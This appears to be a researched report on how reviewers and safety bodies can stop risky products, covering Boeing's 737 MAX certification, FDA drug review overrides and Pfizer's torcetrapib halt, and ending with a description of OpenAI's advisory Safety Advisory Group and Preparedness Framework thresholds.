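| June 2016 | A unit member questions whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing finds "no real requirement violation" and makes minor adjustments | The concern stays inside Boeing |

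Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a failure within four seconds. Hours after managers approved the March 2016 redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed had not heard about the redesign.

Boeing disputes the committee's account of the 2013 meeting. Its lawyer wrote in 2020 that the team had decided to keep using the name MCAS. But according to the same meeting record, that decision applied only inside the company.

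Meanwhile, the FAA increased the share of certification tasks it delegated to Boeing from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. By then it had also delegated safety documents on MCAS that it had first kept for itself. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FAA still had formal authority over the MAX but had passed most of the real authority to Boeing. The Joint Authorities panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to properly assess Boeing's plans for certifying it, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

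On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it, and all 189 people aboard died. On 10 March 2019, a faulty reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

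The unit members who kept quiet may not have broken any rule, since none required them to report design concerns. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, published in February 2021, likewise found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process.

It is less clear that the FAA would have stopped MCAS if it had known more. The Joint Authorities panel's findings suggest that well-informed specialists would probably have noticed that the system could overpower the pilots' other controls. But the FAA's test pilots knew about the redesign and did not tell the colleagues who needed to know.

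The committee's Democratic staff produced the House report, and the committee's Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But a Republican-led investigation by the Senate Commerce Committee was similarly critical. It found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the simulator tests of pilots' reaction times when the FAA was recertifying the MAX.

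### What unit members told Boeing in 2016

In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing surveyed its certification unit. More than 520 members answered, about a third of the unit if it already had 1,500 members. Of those who answered, 39 per cent had perceived potential undue pressure, and four in five of these had encountered it more than once. In response to another question, 29 per cent said they were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of serving both as Boeing's technical experts and as the FAA's representatives.

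People who have felt pressure may be more likely to answer a survey about it, and "potential" undue pressure covers far more than cases in which a manager changed a finding. The survey also covered a range of airliners, as Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* reported, so it doesn't measure pressure on the MAX in particular. But even if nobody who ignored the survey had ever felt pressure, about 200 people, or roughly one in seven unit members, had.

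Other answers were more reassuring. Some 97 per cent understood how to report undue pressure, and Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, cited that figure when members of Congress asked him about the 39 per cent. According to *From WSJ*, an online repost of a Wall Street Journal article, more than 80 per cent were confident that procedures existed to deal with excessive pressure. But people can know and approve of a procedure and still be afraid to use it. The 29 per cent may be the most important number in the survey, because if reviewers expect to suffer for reporting pressure, the company will receive few reports and may conclude that it has no problem.

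Boeing apparently prepared the survey results for all project administrators and unit members across its commercial aircraft programmes. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that they knew about the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue. John Hamilton, then Boeing's chief engineer, testified that the company trained managers in how to treat unit members, and that the FAA had audited its follow-up and agreed with it. Congress received the survey from a whistleblower, not from Boeing. The people running the programme had a warning based on survey data almost two years before the first crash, although it did not mention MCAS.

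### The rudder cable

The FAA's own specialists do not depend on Boeing for their pay, but their managers can overrule them. Managers did this, for example, over the cable that moves the MAX's rudder.

Jet engines occasionally burst and throw out fragments. In 1989, fragments from the tail engine of a DC-10 cut the hydraulic lines that moved its control surfaces, and 112 people died when the plane crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa. Safety rules require manufacturers to minimise this hazard. On the 737, a bursting engine could damage the rudder cable. The FAA accepted that risk on an earlier version in 1997, but warned Boeing that it would have to review its position if the aircraft got new engines.

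In 2016, the FAA offered Boeing a way to show that the MAX, which had new engines, complied with safety rules without a design change. At least six FAA specialists refused to endorse the paper describing the proposal, which triggered a formal safety review. A four-member board appointed a panel of four more engineers and two managers, which decided in January 2017 that the proposal fell below the minimum level of safety in the rules. The board agreed and sent the report to the FAA's certification service for a decision. The manager there closed the matter by replying that the deciding official had considered the recommendations and that the FAA had followed all its rules, orders and procedures. At least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, had recommended against the proposal.

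The managers had the right to do this, and they may have been correct, since engines rarely burst in this way. The cable played no part in either crash. But when the specialists argued that the design was not safe enough, the managers answered that the FAA had followed procedure. That reply did not address the objection and, like the rating committees' unexplained adjustments, left little for anyone to check later. The 1997 decision also seems to have become a precedent despite the warning attached to it, much like the early decisions in NASA's normalization of deviance.

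In a later case, the FAA office overseeing Boeing refused on 22 February 2019 to let the company remove copper foil that protected the 787's wings from lightning. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers overturned the refusal a week later, on 1 March.

Many FAA employees thought that industry had too much influence. In a survey of the agency's aviation safety staff that ended in February 2020, 49 per cent of respondents believed that the agency would not address safety concerns. Shepardson reported that one employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff responded, and their complaints were mainly about senior leaders. Of those who responded, 71 per cent thought that their immediate manager supported safety, and 69 per cent were comfortable reporting a concern.

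### The 2020 act and the 2024 expert panel

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, and several of its provisions correspond to specific failures on the MAX. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a command from the crew. The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. When a manufacturer appeals a certification decision, the official who decides the appeal must give written reasons.

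Other provisions protect the reviewers. Since January 2022, the FAA has had to approve each new member of a unit like Boeing's. It must also give unit members an adviser at the agency, and neither the FAA nor the company may stop them from talking to FAA staff. The law bars supervisors at companies that make large airliners from interfering with a member's work for the FAA. Interference includes harassment, threats, and giving members duties that conflict with that work.

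In June 2020, Boeing set up an organisation to centralise investigations of safety concerns and undue pressure, according to Shepardson. In February 2021, the DOT Office of Inspector General still doubted that the FAA's oversight could reliably identify future high-risk problems in Boeing's unit. It made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them.

The act also required an independent expert panel to examine safety culture at manufacturers with delegated powers. The panel spent about a year on Boeing, read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and conducted over 250 interviews. Its February 2024 report contained 27 findings and 53 recommendations. By then, Boeing had reorganised the management of its certification unit, and the panel found that this had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. It also thought Boeing was communicating the unit's independence effectively.

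But the panel found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that determine who is furloughed first. Employees, including unit members, doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them. The panel also described a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the company over safety culture. It did not set out to investigate particular incidents, so its findings show how managers could retaliate but not how often they did.

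Two months later, SPEEA (2024), the union that represents Boeing's engineers, alleged this kind of retaliation against two engineers, who it said had received identical negative performance reviews after their work for the FAA displeased management. Boeing uses these reviews to decide on raises, promotions and layoffs. It denied retaliating. The identical reviews look suspicious, but they do not prove a motive, because an ordinary poor review would leave the same kind of record.

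A later survey that Boeing commissioned points to modest improvement. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* reported that concerns among unit members seemed to be lessening, although nearly a quarter still feared retaliation, compared with 29 per cent in 2016. An outside firm ran the later survey, and different wording could easily account for a gap of about five percentage points. Asking the same questions every year would be more informative.

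### Three rounds of penalties

The FAA has repeatedly accused Boeing of undermining its unit's independence. The first round of accusations ended with the FAA's *Settlement Agreement* (2015), which resolved 13 enforcement cases. Some of these involved unit members who had promoted Boeing's interests when they should have been representing the agency. Boeing paid $12 million, faced up to $24 million more if it broke the terms, and agreed that the two most senior people in the unit would not advocate for the company.

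In August 2020, the FAA proposed penalties of $1.25 million, mostly over the structure of the delegation programme. It alleged that employees in two units had reported to managers outside the approved structure between November 2017 and July 2019. It also alleged that other Boeing managers had unduly pressured or interfered with unit members between September 2018 and May 2019. Both crashes happened during that period. In February 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $6.6 million, most of it for failing to meet its obligations under the 2015 settlement.

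The third round came in September 2025, when the FAA proposed $3.14 million in penalties for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. These included hundreds of quality failures at Boeing's factory in Renton and at a supplier's plant in Wichita. Some violations related to the accident of 5 January 2024, in which a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The FAA also said that a Boeing employee from outside the unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The unit member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply.

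Boeing had 30 days to respond and said it was reviewing the proposed penalties, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes to Fine Boeing $3.1M Over Widespread Safety Violations* (2025). If the allegation is correct, this is a clear case of undue pressure, but the FAA did learn about it, unlike the concerns of 2015 and 2016, which were never shared outside the company.

A third round of penalties in ten years could mean that the pressure never stopped, that unit members now report more of it, or that the FAA is looking harder, so the number of cases is a poor guide to the trend. The penalties are too small to deter a company of Boeing's size. The $12 million it paid in 2015 was about 0.015 per cent of its gross profit over the years when most of the violations took place.

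Restricting what Boeing may do has probably had more effect. The FAA stopped Boeing's unit from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. After the panel blew out in 2024, it also capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month until October 2025. In these cases the FAA used its stop authority and held to it for years, at considerable cost to Boeing. In late September 2025, two weeks after proposing the penalties, it let the unit issue some certificates again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. The FAA argued that this would give its inspectors more time to watch production.

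### Is delegation to blame?

The FAA could not easily do without delegation. Four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. To take that work back, the agency would have to hire many engineers who understood the latest designs as well as their designers did. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate too. After the crashes, the Transportation Secretary appointed a committee, which reported in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and recommended improving delegation rather than abandoning it.

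Supporters also point to the safety record of American airlines, which had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while the FAA was delegating extensively. The FAA's acting head was still citing that figure in May 2019, after both MAX crashes. The record is impressive, but it covers only American airlines, so it excludes the 346 people who died on the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines flights. Pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to the record, so it is weak evidence of how much delegation helped.

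Some of the failings in the MAX's certification could have happened without delegation. If FAA employees had made every finding, FAA managers could still have overruled their specialists on the rudder cable. The agency's offices could still have failed to tell each other about the MCAS redesign, and they would have been even shorter of engineers. The guidance would still have been based on the assumption that pilots could react within four seconds.

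Other failures came from the way the FAA and Boeing managed delegation. The FAA chose to delegate responsibility for the MCAS safety documents to Boeing, and it let Boeing managers filter what unit members told the agency. Boeing let some unit members report to the wrong managers. The programme could have avoided all of these practices, and the 2020 act changed several of them.

Delegation itself leaves reviewers open to pressure over pay and careers, because the company employs them. It can move them to a separate department and punish managers who threaten them, but it still sets their salaries and can lay them off. The expert panel found this weakness after Boeing's reorganisation and more than three years after the reform act. If the FAA paid the reviewers or controlled their careers, the risk would shrink, but they would become more like FAA staff and might gradually lose the close knowledge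 of Boeing's designs that makes them useful. That knowledge mattered in 2015 and 2016, when members of the unit raised the questions about the single sensor and the repeated activations.

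## Drug safety review at regulators and companies

The American government's drug reviewers work for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so a drug manufacturer cannot cut their pay or lay them off, as Boeing can with members of its certification unit. Even so, 18 per cent of the FDA reviewers who answered a survey question in late 2002 had felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations about it. In 2006, Pfizer gave up its most important experimental drug on the day a safety committee advised it to, although the committee could not force it to.

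### Who can stop a drug

While a company is testing a drug, its safety staff collect reports of side effects and can recommend halting a trial, but management decides. For a large trial, the company usually also appoints a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians. The committee knows which patients are getting the new drug and which are getting the comparison treatment, information normally kept from the patients, their doctors and the company. It meets regularly to check whether one group is faring worse. The committee, too, can only recommend stopping a trial, but the FDA can order it.

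To sell the drug, the company must apply to the FDA. *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, the FDA's parent department, describes the review. Specialists in medicine, statistics, pharmacology and chemistry each review their part of the application, and a second reviewer in the same discipline checks their work. The FDA may also ask an advisory committee of outside experts to vote, usually in public. A division or office director then decides. A refusal binds the company, but the directors don't have to follow reviewers' recommendations.

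The FDA rarely uses its power to withdraw a drug that is already on the market. Ten drugs left the American market for safety reasons between 2000 and early 2006, according to *Drug Safety* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. The manufacturers withdrew all ten voluntarily, although the FDA had sometimes asked them to.

### Review deadlines

In 1992, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay fees that the FDA spends on faster reviews. In return, the FDA accepted time targets. By 2002, it aimed to decide 90 per cent of standard applications within 10 months and 90 per cent of priority applications (those for drugs that improve significantly on existing ones) within 6 months. In 2000, the fees covered $86 million of the $187 million that the FDA's drug centre spent on reviewing applications.

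No law requires the FDA to meet the targets, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes. But the agency reports its results to Congress every year, and Congress has to renew the fees every five years. Companies help negotiate the targets. They cannot turn to a rival reviewer, as the banks that paid rating agencies could, but they can influence which work the FDA can fund. Until 2002, the agency could not spend any of the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale.

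The system helped patients who were waiting for treatment. The median approval time for standard drugs with a new active ingredient fell from 27 months in 1993 to 19 months in 2001, and the fees paid for about 700 additional staff.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, asked whether the deadlines also led to worse decisions. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline, and the odds of a later boxed warning, the most serious warning on a drug label, were 4.4 times as high. Both estimates were very uncertain, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

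FDA staff replied that the study had misclassified some drugs, and that the difference was no longer statistically significant in the agency's own data. Carpenter acknowledged mistakes but said that the FDA's records contained errors too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He revised the figures and maintained his conclusion. In the revised data, 88 drugs approved near a deadline had a 15 per cent chance of a severe safety problem. That is only about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result.

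Even a reliable correlation would not show that haste caused the problems, because reviewers may approve straightforward drugs early and take until the deadline over doubtful ones. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. They also found signs that deadlines cut deliberation short late in the review.

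The inspector general's audit makes that explanation more plausible. For 15 new drugs that the FDA approved in 2001, companies submitted 27 per cent of their label amendments in the last 14 days of the review. Planning and holding an advisory committee meeting took about two months, and managers said the time targets discouraged such meetings. Meetings on new drug applications fell from 40 in 1998 to 23 in 2001. Companies were also submitting fewer applications, but the share of approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell too, from 19 to 12 per cent.

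There is little evidence that drugs as a whole became less safe. By the FDA's count, 2.5 per cent of new drugs submitted in the ten years before the fees began were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 2.8 per cent in the following ten years. The Institute of Medicine's *A Culture of Safety* (2007), a chapter of an independent assessment requested by the FDA, cautioned that withdrawals are too rare to settle whether safety changed and don't show how safe the drugs still on sale are. It is possible that faster review did no harm in general but that decisions made in the final weeks before a deadline were somewhat worse.

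### What reviewers reported in 2002

The inspector general surveyed all the drug centre's reviewers and their division directors. *FDA Scientists Issued Early Warnings on Drug Approvals*, a press release from PEER, an advocacy group that obtained the full results, reports that 846 people received the survey and 47 per cent completed it. According to Fox News' *Survey*, 360 people answered the question about pressure, and 63 of them said they had experienced it. Even if nobody else had experienced pressure, that is about one in 13 of everyone surveyed.

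Reviewers were asked whether they had "ever" been pressured to approve a drug, so an incident from ten years earlier counted as much as one from the previous week. They were not asked who had applied the pressure. A director who wants to meet a deadline has no commercial interest in the drug, so some of these cases would not be undue pressure in the sense used for Boeing. In 2006, another advocacy group, the Union of Concerned Scientists, put the same question to the centre's staff, and 41 of 217 (nearly 19 per cent) said yes, so the problem had apparently persisted without growing.

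Lack of time was a more common complaint. Some 58 per cent of respondents thought six months was too short for a priority review, and 25 per cent thought ten months was too short for a standard one. Among those who had been at the FDA for at least five years, 40 per cent thought the process had become worse at allowing in-depth reviews.

Some reviewers also doubted that they could disagree. Of those who responded, 21 per cent thought that their workplace allowed differing scientific opinions to a small extent or not at all. In a separate survey by the drug centre, a third were uncomfortable expressing such opinions. The inspector general's staff read the files on the 15 new drugs approved in 2001 and found one documented disagreement. Some teams probably did agree, but reviewers may also have kept quiet to avoid slowing the review. The FDA's dispute procedure had no time limits, so a reviewer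 who used it could not tell how long it would delay a decision.

The survey also found that nearly two-thirds of respondents were confident in the FDA's safety decisions, and reviewers said in interviews that they were not ignoring important data to meet deadlines. The HHS Office of Inspector General had no evidence of a danger to public health, though it had not looked for any. It called the findings a significant warning signal about how the FDA managed its reviews.

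### Vioxx and the office that could only advise

Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, in 1999. It then ran a trial to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. Patients taking Vioxx had more heart attacks than those taking naproxen. One possible explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA later added the heart attack finding to Vioxx's label.

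In 2001, the FDA's drug safety office examined reports of side effects from Vioxx. Its staff concluded that they could not establish that the drug caused heart problems, because many users were older people, who often have heart problems anyway. The office therefore had no clear finding at that point for anyone to override.

The disagreement came in 2004. David Graham, an associate director in the safety office, led a study of the records of 1.39 million patients, including 26,748 who had taken Vioxx. It found that high doses tripled the risk of heart attacks and sudden cardiac death. Senator Chuck Grassley alleged that FDA officials had "silenced" Graham several weeks before Merck withdrew the drug, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. Merck did so on 30 September 2004, after the monitoring committee of another of the company's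 trials recommended stopping it early. That trial showed that taking Vioxx for more than 18 months doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke.

Graham testified about Vioxx and the FDA's role at a Senate hearing that November (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*, 2004). Kweder, deputy director of the office that approves new drugs, defended the FDA's drug review as a "gold standard". The acting head of the drug centre called Graham's research "junk science", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Graham's superiors were entitled to question his methods, but publicly disparaging a reviewer may discourage others from speaking up.

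The weakness GAO found was partly structural. The Office of New Drugs approved drugs and also decided what to do if one later proved dangerous. The safety office could only advise it. In 2005, the new-drugs office had 715 staff and the safety office had 106. Eight directors had led the safety office in ten years, four of them in an acting role.

GAO's detailed studies of four other drugs, which did not include Vioxx, show how the arrangement worked. In March 2004, safety staff recommended a boxed warning for Bextra, a painkiller similar to Vioxx, because its risk of serious skin reactions was 8 to 13 times that of comparable drugs. The new-drugs division initially disagreed but accepted the warning about five months later, after asking for a further analysis.

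Safety staff could also be barred from presenting their findings. In 2002, they recommended withdrawing Arava, an arthritis drug, because of liver damage. The new-drugs division thought their analysis lacked scientific merit and did not let them present it to the advisory committee in March 2003. In February 2004, managers stopped a safety epidemiologist from presenting an analysis that linked antidepressants to suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children. The managers considered it too preliminary because the drug companies might have classified the events inconsistently.

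The epidemiologist turned out to be right about the antidepressants, and the FDA required a boxed warning later that year. The directors of the drug centre and the new-drugs office told GAO that restricting the presentation had been a mistake. Arava is still on sale, though it received a boxed warning about liver injury in 2010. The new-drugs division may have been right to reject a withdrawal, but the advisory committee could have judged the evidence better if it had heard both sides.

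Safety staff often did not learn what became of their advice. Some told GAO that their reports disappeared into a "black hole", and the director of the new-drugs office conceded that staff there probably did not explain why they rejected recommendations. The safety office could not give GAO a summary of the recommendations that safety staff had made in 2004 because it did not track them, so managers could not count the objections that had gone unanswered.

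The safety office also had limited control over what it examined. Its main surveillance division completed roughly 600 reports in 2004. The new-drugs office requested 71 per cent of them, while the division started only 7 per cent on its own initiative, a share that had been falling. Reviewers who mostly answer other people's questions are less likely to find problems that those people have not thought of.

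The Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007) recommended that the safety office and the new-drugs office share authority over safety measures after a drug is approved, and that someone from the safety office join every new drug's review team. Some managers had told the institute that the safety office lacked qualified staff and analytical sophistication, and that its conflict with the new-drugs office was a squabble that did not need their attention. The institute disagreed, and thought that reorganising the safety office four times in ten years had not changed how the two offices treated each other.

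The FDA's response, *The Future of Drug Safety*, listed organisational changes to improve communication between review and safety staff. In 2007, Congress gave the agency new powers to require safety studies and label changes after approval. In 2009, the review and safety offices signed an agreement that gave the safety office a larger part in decisions about significant safety issues.

### Three overrides

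The safety office had struggled to be heard after approval. In three later cases, reviewers objected before the drug was approved, and senior officials knew exactly what the objections were. All three drugs treat serious diseases for which patients had few or no alternatives.

| Drug | Who objected | Who decided to approve | What they wrote down | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eteplirsen, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy (2016) | The review team and Ellis Unger, an office director; the advisory committee narrowly voted against | Janet Woodcock, head of the drug centre; Commissioner Robert Califf upheld the decision | Both sides' arguments, the appeal and Califf's decision, all published | European regulators refused the drug in 2018; the company missed the original 2020 date for a confirmatory trial |
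| Aducanumab, for Alzheimer's disease (2021) | The FDA's statisticians and nearly all of the advisory committee | Leaders of the neuroscience office and the drug centre | The dissent and the reasons for approval, but incomplete records of contacts with the company | Medicare restricted coverage in 2022; the company dropped the drug in 2024 |
| Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne (2023 and 2024) | The review teams, joined in 2024 by senior managers | Peter Marks, head of the FDA's biologics centre | Marks's reasons and the staff's objections, published | Two teenagers died of liver failure in 2025; the FDA narrowed the approval |

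Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease in which boys lose the ability to walk and usually die young, because they make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. Eteplirsen's maker, Sarepta, had tested the drug's effect on walking in only 12 boys. In a later study, dystrophin rose on average from 0.16 to 0.44 per cent of the normal level. Woodcock thought the increase was reasonably likely to help patients. That is the legal test for accelerated approval, a conditional approval that requires the company to confirm the benefit afterwards. Unger thought the increase was far too small and appealed.

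An internal board examined the appeal, and its chair criticised how early and how closely Woodcock had involved herself in the review. Reviewers who know what the head of their centre wants before they finish may find it harder to reach a different conclusion. Califf deferred to Woodcock's judgement, so Unger lost. But he had a formal way to appeal to the top of the agency, and outsiders could read the whole dispute.

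Biogen stopped both main trials of its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2019 because they seemed unlikely to succeed. A later analysis of fuller data found a benefit at the high dose in one trial and none in the other. The FDA's neurologists found the positive trial persuasive, but its statisticians did not. In November 2020, an FDA advisory committee voted on whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain.

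At that meeting, FDA officials had said they were not using the drug's effect on amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of Alzheimer's patients, as evidence of a benefit. In June 2021, the FDA granted accelerated approval based on that effect. The officials had changed the standard for approval after the drug seemed likely to fail the original one, and they did not consult the committee about the new standard. Three committee members resigned.

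Two U.S. House committees reported in December 2022 that the FDA had worked unusually closely with Biogen and had failed to keep proper records of many of their contacts. Biogen ended the confirmatory trial when it discontinued the drug, so whether the drug benefits patients was never confirmed. Biogen said the decision was not based on safety or efficacy concerns.

Marks overruled his staff on Elevidys twice. In 2023, he granted accelerated approval for children aged four and five who could still walk, after the advisory committee voted 8 to 6 in favour. Sarepta's larger trial then missed its main goal, but Marks found the secondary measures persuasive, such as how quickly children could get up from the floor. In June 2024, he extended the approval to older patients, including those who could no longer walk, against the recommendations of the reviewers and the director of the gene therapy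 office.

Both teenagers who died of liver failure in 2025 could no longer walk, so they belonged to the group that Marks had added in 2024. The reviewers had mainly objected that the evidence of benefit was weak, and the risk of liver injury was already known, so the deaths do not prove them right. But a serious risk is harder to justify when the benefit is doubtful. In July 2025, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments. The company first refused, then agreed to pause them. That November, the FDA added a boxed warning and restricted the therapy to patients who can walk.

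### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

The FDA approves dozens of new drugs a year, so three controversial cases are a small sample. In January 2025, the inspector general published a review of 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three, including eteplirsen and aducanumab. On that evidence, FDA leaders did not routinely override their reviewers before 2025.

Marks left in March 2025 under pressure from the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., with whom he had clashed over vaccines. His successor, Vinay Prasad, had criticised the FDA for approving drugs on weak evidence. In May 2025, reviewers recommended approving Covid-19 vaccines from Novavax and Moderna for people aged 12 and over. Prasad limited approval to people over 65 and younger people at higher risk, and explained in memos that the benefit for healthy younger people was uncertain.

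The reviewers had wanted to approve the vaccines and their superior was stricter, so these decisions were not overrides as defined here. Prasad also recorded his reasons. But reviewers can lose real authority to a cautious leader as well as a permissive one, because in both cases staff learn that their conclusions may not matter much.

In February 2026, the FDA refused to review Moderna's application for a new flu vaccine. Prasad signed the refusal letter, which objected to the vaccine Moderna used for comparison in its trial. The news outlet STAT reported that he had overruled staff who were ready to begin the review. About a week later, after meeting with the company, the FDA accepted a revised application. The reversal may have corrected a mistake, but a company that sees the FDA reverse a refusal within days has reason to contest the next one.

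Reviewers also faced shorter deadlines. In June 2025, the FDA announced vouchers for products that serve national priorities and aimed to decide on those products in one or two months. In 2002, most reviewers thought six months was too short for a priority review. Technology and earlier access to a company's data may save reviewers some time. Richard Pazdur, who had led the FDA's cancer drug reviews for many years, became head of the drug centre in November 2025 and announced his retirement about three weeks later. He had reportedly questioned the voucher programme's speed and legal basis.

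The FDA has become more open about why it declines to approve products. In 2003, the inspector general criticised it for revealing almost nothing about why it turned drugs down. In July 2025, it published more than 200 letters declining to approve products, and it later promised to release new ones promptly. These letters show outsiders when the FDA has used its stop authority, though they contain only the agency's final position and not the disagreements behind it.

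### When an override is justified

Officials who overrule reviewers are often doing their job. The law gives the decision to the FDA as a whole, and the agency's leaders have to answer to Congress and the public for it. Reviewers also disagree with one another. The neurologists and statisticians disagreed over aducanumab, so any decision on it would have gone against some of them.

Reviewers may also be too cautious. Congress tends to investigate more when the FDA approves an unsafe drug than when it refuses a good one, as the Institute of Medicine noted, because patients who die for lack of a treatment are harder to identify. For a fatal disease with no good treatment, a senior official might reasonably accept weaker evidence than a statistician would. Many families of boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy asked the FDA to accept weaker evidence, and they understood the disease better than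 most officials.

This defence is strongest when the approval is provisional, so that if a drug turns out not to work, the FDA learns that quickly and withdraws it. But the record of completing follow-up studies is poor. By February 2002, companies had completed 882 of the 2,400 commitments on file at the FDA, most of which were for further studies after approval. One estimate cited by GAO put the completion rate for such studies at 24 per cent between 1991 and 2003. Many of the unfinished studies may not have been due yet, but the FDA had few ways to make companies complete them.

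If the condition on a provisional approval is never met, the approval becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and simplified the procedure for withdrawing drugs whose trials fail. A company has a stronger incentive to finish a trial if it could lose the drug's approval by delaying.

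### How Pfizer stopped torcetrapib

By 2006, Pfizer needed a successor to its cholesterol drug Lipitor, the world's best-selling medicine, which would soon lose patent protection. It had spent about $800 million on torcetrapib, a drug that raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol. On 30 November, Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, told investors that torcetrapib could be one of the most important drugs of their generation.

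Pfizer was testing torcetrapib in about 15,000 people at high risk of heart disease. Half took it with Lipitor, and half took Lipitor alone. On Saturday 2 December, the trial's monitoring committee reported that 82 people in the torcetrapib group had died, compared with 51 in the other group, and recommended stopping. Pfizer ended the trial that day and abandoned the drug. Its shares fell by about 10 per cent on the Monday.

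The committee could only advise, but several features made its advice hard to resist. Its members did not work for Pfizer and would not share in the drug's profits. Only they could see the results for each group during the trial, so Pfizer's managers could not gradually get used to a growing number of deaths, the way NASA's managers got used to damaged O-rings.

The committee also had a statistical limit for excess deaths, which the trial's rules had set before anyone knew the results. If torcetrapib had no effect on survival, a gap as large as 82 deaths to 51 would arise by chance less than once in a hundred trials. And because the committee was counting deaths, there was little room to argue about how to classify events, as FDA managers had argued about the antidepressant data.

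Ignoring the advice would have been dangerous for Pfizer. Doctors running the trial had a duty to protect their patients, and regulators would have learned of the recommendation. The FDA was also very unlikely to approve a heart drug that increased deaths, and Merck was facing thousands of lawsuits over Vioxx. Pfizer gave up less by stopping than the $800 million suggests, because the drug had lost most of its value once the committee had seen the deaths. But Pfizer could have asked for more data or another analysis, and it did neither.

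An independent safety committee also stopped a trial of epoetin, an anaemia drug, in breast cancer patients after it found more deaths and tumour growth, according to *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions*. The drug's maker, Ortho Biotech, had funded the trial.

An independent committee can still fail to recognise a danger. In late 1999, the monitoring committee for the trial that compared Vioxx with naproxen saw that serious heart problems and deaths were more common among patients taking Vioxx, but it let the trial continue. The trial's purpose was to count stomach problems, and the committee had no limit for heart attacks at which to stop the trial.

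## OpenAI: an advisory group, reorganisations and the halts of 2026

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only give advice, as was true of the committee that stopped Pfizer's trial. Unlike that committee, which consisted of outsiders, the group is made up of OpenAI's own leaders, appointed by the chief executive or a delegate. Since 2024, OpenAI has dissolved or moved several safety teams and launched an update that some of its testers had doubts about. It has also paused training twice and withheld a model shortly before its planned release.

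### What the Safety Advisory Group can decide

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI may then release it only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too, and must halt further development until it has specified them.

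For each release that the framework covers, staff write up the test results in a Capabilities Report, and the group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. A Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, and the evidence that they work. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. Under the framework, the group's recommendations should be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

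The group's review is advisory. Appendix B of the framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate, who can accept a risk that the group considers too high. The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. Leadership may also decide without the group, because OpenAI did not want the group to be able to "filibuster".

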